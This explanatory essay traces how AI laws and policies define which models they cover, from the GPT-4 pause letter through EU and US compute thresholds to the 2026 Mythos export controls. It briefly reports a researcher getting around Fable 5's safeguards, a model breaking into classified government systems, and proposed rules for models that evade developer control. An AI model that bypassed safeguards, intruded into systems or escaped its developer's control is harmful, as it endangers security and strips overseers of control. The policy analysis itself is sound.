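Legislators have to state in advance which models a rule covers, in terms that a company can apply to its own model and a court can enforce. This gives them less freedom than forecasters, who can revise a prediction whenever a new model surprises them.

The best-known early attempt to set a limit on AI development by reference to an existing model was the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (March 2023). The Future of Life Institute called for a public and verifiable six-month pause on training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", and for governments to impose a moratorium if companies did not act quickly. Over 31,000 people have signed the letter.

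The organisers also used GPT-4 as evidence for their statement that AI systems were becoming "human-competitive at general tasks". They cited OpenAI's technical report on the model and the "Sparks" paper, whose tests outsiders could not repeat on the same version of GPT-4.

### What "more powerful" meant

Critics objected that nobody knew what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant. The organisers responded nine days later in the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). They said most researchers regarded the total computation in a training run as a good proxy for a model's power, so a pause could apply to runs above some threshold, but they didn't propose a figure. Elsewhere on the page, they described the pause as covering models "larger than GPT-4".

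Whether a model exceeds GPT-4 can depend on whether the comparison uses power, size or training compute. A model with more parameters than GPT-4 may perform worse if its developer trains it on too little text, and one trained with less compute may perform better if its developer uses better methods. OpenAI had published neither GPT-4's size nor its training compute, so only OpenAI could have applied a limit based on either one exactly.

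Still, the organisers' answer was sensible for a pause on training. An inspector who visits a laboratory halfway through a training run has no finished model to test, but can count the chips and the hours. Public results would have come too late to check compliance. On Epoch AI's index, no model overtook GPT-4 until February 2024, five months after a six-month pause would have ended. This doesn't show that anyone paused, because developers train models months before they release them.

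### The European line at 10<sup>25</sup>

European Union negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023. It puts extra duties on general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", which mainly means models with "high-impact capabilities". The Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It doesn't name those models, and the group changes whenever somebody releases a better one.

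The Act also sets a fixed threshold, presuming that a model has high-impact capabilities if its developer used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train it. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study by outside experts for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, explains that the developer must then notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattack. A developer above the threshold may try to show that its model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission may classify a model below the threshold as risky, so the threshold determines who has to make the case.

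GPT-4 probably exceeds it. Outsiders can estimate a model's training compute by multiplying the number of chips, their peak speed, the length of the run and the share of the peak speed that the chips achieve. GPT-4 reportedly used about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips, each with a peak of 3.12 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second. If they ran for 90 days (7.8 million seconds) at a third of their peak speed, the total is

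25,000 × (3.12 × 10<sup>14</sup>) × (7.8 × 10<sup>6</sup>) × ⅓ ≈ 2 × 10<sup>25</sup>.

The 90 days of training and the third of peak chip speed are assumptions that reproduce the usual estimate. Erben and colleagues say that leading training runs usually last two to four months and that chips typically achieve 20% to 60% of their peak speed. Across those ranges, GPT-4's training compute could be from 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, slightly below the European threshold, to 5 × 10<sup>25</sup>.

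Erben and colleagues write that legislators "likely" chose 10<sup>25</sup> to capture models as capable as the most advanced ones at the time of drafting. GPT-4 led Epoch's index throughout 2023, so it must have been among the models legislators wanted to cover. But the article containing the number doesn't name a model, so they may not have chosen the threshold with GPT-4 specifically in mind.

The match between the threshold and GPT-4's estimated compute adds little to this argument, because legislators like round numbers. A threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> would have covered no models, and one of 10<sup>24</sup> would have covered many that were well behind the leaders. Anyone who wanted a power of ten that covered only the top few models in 2023 would have chosen 10<sup>25</sup>, with or without an estimate for GPT-4.

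### The American line at 10<sup>26</sup>

In October 2023, President Joe Biden signed an executive order that required developers to tell the Secretary of Commerce about models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. According to Mondaq's *California Dreamin'* (2024), a California bill, SB 1047, used the same figure and added a second condition, a training cost above $100 million. In July 2024, no existing model had reached that number of operations. The largest known training run, for Google's Gemini Ultra, used an estimated 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

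The American threshold was about five times GPT-4's estimated compute and twice Gemini Ultra's. The leading models of the day already exceeded the European threshold, while the American one covered only models that did not exist yet. The American approach was therefore closer to that of the pause letter, which also did not cover GPT-4 itself.

President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and California's governor vetoed SB 1047. The same number still appears in SB 53, which California adopted in September 2025, and in New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027.

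| Rule | Training compute above | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10<sup>25</sup> | None, but the developer can contest the presumption |
| US executive order of 2023 (revoked) | 10<sup>26</sup> | None for the main reporting duty |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed), July 2024 version | 10<sup>26</sup> | Training cost above $100 million |
| California SB 53 | 10<sup>26</sup> | Heaviest duties only for developers with revenue above $500 million |
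| New York RAISE Act, 2025 version | 10<sup>26</sup> | Training cost above $100 million; separate rule for distilled models |

The 2025 version of New York's act, since amended, also covered any model that a developer made by distilling a covered one, if the new model's compute cost more than $5 million. A compute threshold alone would miss most of these distilled models because training them takes so little compute.

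Once a rule covers a model, the developer's duties are fairly similar from place to place. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington research institute CSIS, finds four duties that recur in state bills and in laws abroad. Developers must write a safety plan, publish at least part of it, assess their models for dangerous capabilities and take steps to prevent catastrophes.

### How a fixed line ages

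A compute threshold becomes outdated in two ways. More models cross it as developers spend more on training, and models below it become more capable as training methods improve.

Epoch AI counted over 30 models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations by June 2025. Erben and colleagues forecast the number for three dates between August 2025 and August 2026, and the lowest and highest limits of their forecasts were 25 and 2,007 models. This eighty-fold range makes it hard for a regulator to plan its staffing, but even the low end is far more than a handful of leading models.

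The Act's compute threshold also no longer matches its own definition. A model like GPT-4 would score about 126 on Epoch's index today, 47 points below Claude Fable 5.2. If a developer trained such a model now with 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the law would presume that it matched or exceeded the most advanced models, and the developer would have to argue that it didn't.

Better methods have the opposite effect. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of *f* each year, then after *t* years a developer can match GPT-4 with

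(2 × 10<sup>25</sup>) / *f*<sup>*t*</sup> operations.

If the training compute needed to match GPT-4 falls by a factor of 3 a year, it is about 7 × 10<sup>23</sup> after three years. At a factor of 6, the central estimate of Ho and colleagues, it is about 9 × 10<sup>22</sup>, less than a hundredth of the European threshold. The compute needs to halve only once to reach the threshold of 10<sup>25</sup>, which takes five to eight months at these rates. So by November 2023, a month before negotiators agreed on the Act, a developer could in theory have matched GPT-4 without crossing the threshold. The rates are very uncertain, especially for large models, so the date is only illustrative.

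DeepSeek-R1 came close to OpenAI's best on mathematics and programming, with estimated training compute of less than half the European threshold and about a twenty-fifth of the American one. DeepSeek built R1 on an earlier model, V3, which uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual approximation of six operations per parameter per token, training V3 took about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that about 20% of R1's compute went into post-training, which would bring the total to about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup>.

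### Raising, lowering or replacing the line

The AI Act lets the Commission update the threshold without a new law as technology develops. In California, a state department recommends changes each year, but the legislature has to pass them.

Erben and colleagues see a case for lowering the European compute threshold, because better methods now achieve the same ability with less compute. They also see a case for raising it, because regulators have limited staff and a model that was risky when new may become less so once society has built defences. They recommend raising it to 10<sup>26</sup> and aiming to cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They think the current threshold covers older models that probably pose no systemic risk.

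Lowering the threshold by a factor of 6 a year to follow GPT-4's ability would have brought it to 9 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations after three years, below the 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> that OpenAI used for GPT-3. The law would then treat GPT-3, a model from 2020, as a systemic risk because it had used its compute inefficiently. Legislators could exclude old models by adding a training date, but Erben and colleagues think this would complicate the law considerably.

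Raising the threshold creates a problem that their recommendation doesn't fully address. Epoch roughly estimates that GPT-5 used three times as much compute as GPT-4, or about 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. A threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> would have missed it in August 2025, when it was the most capable model on Epoch's index. The Commission could still have classified it as risky, but it would have had to make that decision itself, and the main purpose of a presumption is to spare regulators such decisions.

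A threshold that moves automatically could keep pace with developers. Erben and colleagues consider setting it at a tenth of the size of the largest known training run. But a developer starting a run that lasts several months would not know what the threshold would be when the run ended, and companies could influence it by choosing when to disclose their largest runs. They suggest reviews twice a year, and lean towards a permanent expert body that follows the technology continuously.

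The main argument for compute thresholds is that compute is known early. A developer usually knows one to three weeks before the main training run that its model will exceed the threshold. Outsiders can check the figure from the hardware without learning how the model works. The burden also falls on companies that can afford it, since large training runs are expensive.

A model's training compute can be counted in more than one way. The Act counts "cumulative" compute, and its preamble includes compute used to generate artificial training data. If a developer combines ten models, each trained with 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the result could count as 10<sup>25</sup> or 10<sup>26</sup>. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest component, for practical reasons, but they admit that a developer could use this rule to hide compute. They also note that the two standard ways of estimating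 a model's compute can differ by a factor of two.

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose regulating large developers, much as financial regulators supervise banks, instead of setting thresholds for models. They argue that a system's abilities depend increasingly on the software around the model and the computing power used to run it, which training compute does not measure. They also expect regulators to struggle to keep a compute threshold up to date.

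Several recent proposals combine the two approaches. SB 53 uses both compute and revenue. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the framework Anthropic published in June would cover companies that train very large models and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Revenue and spending tests go out of date more slowly than a compute threshold, because a company's size doesn't depend on how efficient its training methods are. But they wouldn't cover a small company that matched the leading models at low cost.

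### DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 in political debate

Reference systems also affect policy when politicians treat a release as a sign of how fast AI is advancing or who is ahead. This effect is easy to overestimate because governments make decisions about AI so often that almost any release will happen close in time to one.

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. The investor Marc Andreessen called it AI's "Sputnik moment", the phrase Kai-Fu Lee had used for AlphaGo's effect on China, and Trump called it a wake-up call for American industry. The comparison with Sputnik was loose, because the Soviet Union had launched the first satellite, while DeepSeek had come close to matching a model that an American company already sold. People were surprised by how small the gap was and how little compute DeepSeek had used.

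Trump revoked Biden's executive order, including its 10<sup>26</sup> threshold, on the day R1 came out. The Republican Party had promised the repeal in its platform the previous July, so the shared date is not evidence that R1 prompted it.

In other cases the influence is documented. In February 2025 a Democrat and a Republican in the House of Representatives introduced the No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act. Its sponsors were worried about data reaching the Chinese government, which has little to do with how R1 compared with other models. R1's abilities mattered more to technical advice. Erben and colleagues cite V3 and R1 as the latest evidence that better methods reduce the compute a model needs. They add that reasoning models from DeepSeek and other companies had changed the field so much that they would probably have made different recommendations a year earlier.

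The evidence that GPT-5 influenced policy is weaker. Two days after its release in August 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, wrote that leading models were clustering around similar levels of performance and that predictions of a rapid take-off had been wrong. Later models have weakened this argument that progress was slowing. The administration had already published a plan favouring light regulation two weeks before GPT-5 came out. Despite talk of a slowdown, California's governor signed SB 53, which regulates frontier models, less than eight weeks after the release. People seem to have used GPT-5 as a new argument for positions they already held.

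### Claude Mythos and the order of June 2026

Claude Mythos Preview is the reference system most likely to have changed policy. Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026, and on 2 June Trump signed an order on frontier models. Free Malaysia Today's *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models* (2026) states that concerns over Mythos triggered the order.

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* doesn't mention Mythos. It lets developers give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before they release it to other partners. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Participation is voluntary, and the order rules out compulsory licensing.

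The order's definition of a covered model is the strongest sign of a link to Mythos. Officials develop a classified benchmark of AI models' cybersecurity abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models exceed the threshold. The order contains no compute figure. Mythos Preview stood out in cybersecurity, and a general concern about AI would more naturally have led to a test that also covered biology or other dangers. This is good circumstantial evidence, but the order's wording doesn't prove what prompted it.

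A benchmark avoids the two ways a compute threshold becomes outdated, because it measures the ability that worries the government. However, nobody can apply it until the model exists, at least in an early form. This benchmark is also secret, so a developer has to ask the government whether its model is covered. The Next Web reported in August that officials had finished the framework on time but would not publish it.

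The US government's AI framework reportedly covers models that are closed-source, state of the art and a risk to national security (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*). A person familiar with the government's briefing said that officials had not clearly defined the last two terms. "State of the art" is a comparison with other systems and leaves the same questions open as "more powerful than GPT-4" did in 2023. The framework also appears to leave out open-weight models, including the Chinese models that most worry US officials.

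### The export restriction

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 a week after the order, and three days later the Commerce Department imposed export controls on both. The voluntary framework didn't exist yet, so the department used a law designed for goods and technology that cross borders.

Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, traces the decision to a researcher at Amazon who found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive passed the warning to the government. The restriction barred foreign nationals from using the two models, even inside the United States, and Anthropic complied by switching them off for everyone.

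| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview and withholds it from the public |
| 2 June | Trump signs the order on frontier models |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | Commerce Department restricts both; Anthropic switches them off |
| 26 June | Commerce Department allows selected US organisations to use Mythos 5 |
| 30 June | Commerce Department lifts the remaining restrictions |

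The dispute centered on a comparison with older models. Anthropic argued that the same weakness affected models already on sale for months, so the restriction would not remove the danger. More than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives made a related argument in a letter to the government. According to Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026), they called the Mythos models "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good at these tasks". Many said they regularly used other models for such work.

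The evidence on the other side was alarming. Senator Mark Warner told a hearing on 11 June that, according to the head of the NSA, Mythos had broken into almost all of the government's classified systems within hours. An official later confirmed to the Associated Press that an Anthropic model had found vulnerabilities in such systems. But neither account shows how an older model would have done with the same access and time.

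The UK's AI Security Institute did make that comparison in April, when Mythos Preview was the only model that had completed the institute's simulated attack. But by June the relevant comparison was with the best models that an attacker could still use. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had come out in April and was about four months behind Mythos Preview on Epoch's trend for cybersecurity. If a rival model is nearly as good, restricting one company's models gives defenders a little time at most and takes a tool away from them. The experts seem to have had the better argument on this point, though many of them had a stake in the outcome because they used such models in their own work.

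The department lifted its export controls in two steps. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) reports that it first let around 100 organisations use Mythos 5, then removed the remaining restrictions after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and deal with them. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Gokkoyun, 2026) quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that his staff had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. But neither side explained what had changed technically, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026). Other developers therefore couldn't learn from the case what level of capability would lead to controls or what level of protection would be enough to lift them.

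The effect extended beyond Anthropic. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI complied with a similar request to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, while warning that this should not become normal procedure.

The episode also influenced proposals in Congress. When Representative Ted Lieu presented a bill in July on slowing or shutting down dangerous AI systems, he pointed to Mythos and Fable. Mandiner's *Kikapcsolási jogot adnának az amerikai kormánynak a mesterséges intelligencia fölött* (2026) reports his complaint that the Commerce Department had to fall back awkwardly on an export law. The models' influence on this bill is documented because its sponsor named them himself. The evidence is weaker for another draft, by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. *The Obernolte-Trahan AI Proposal* (Steidler, 2026) calls Mythos essential to understanding why the law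 is needed, but Steidler is a commentator who wasn't speaking for the sponsors.

### Rules that name a model

Neither the laws in the table nor the order of June 2026 define the models they cover by comparison with a named system. Where governments have named particular models or developers, those were the targets of the measure. The Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the bill on government devices covered DeepSeek's products. Neither measure would have applied to an equally capable model from another company.

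Policy proposals often use a named AI system as a reference point. The pause letter used GPT-4, and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, used Mythos when it warned in May 2026 that America's adversaries would eventually have "Mythos-level capabilities". It put China seven to eight months behind the United States, which would mean China reaching that level in November or December, counting from April. An adviser can use such a label loosely to convey urgency, but a regulator who had to decide whether a particular Chinese model had reached "Mythos level" would first have to choose between the two versions of Mythos Preview, which differed greatly in cybersecurity ability.

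A law that used GPT-4 as its standard would need to specify a snapshot, a set of tasks, a harness and the margin by which a new model had to outperform GPT-4. It would also depend on OpenAI to keep the snapshot running. OpenAI has since withdrawn the March 2023 version, so if governments had turned the pause letter into law word for word, regulators would now have to rely on old test results. A law based on a compute figure wouldn't depend on anyone preserving an old model.

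Anthropic's draft bill of October 2026 limits its most drastic power by predicted harm, not by comparison with a reference system. The government could ask a court to halt a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of disaster, which the draft sets at losses above $1 billion or over 50 people dead or badly hurt. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control. A limit defined by harm doesn't go out of date when better models appear, but somebody has to predict the harm, and the obvious evidence is what earlier models did under similar conditions. Congress had not passed any federal AI law when CNA reported on the draft in October.
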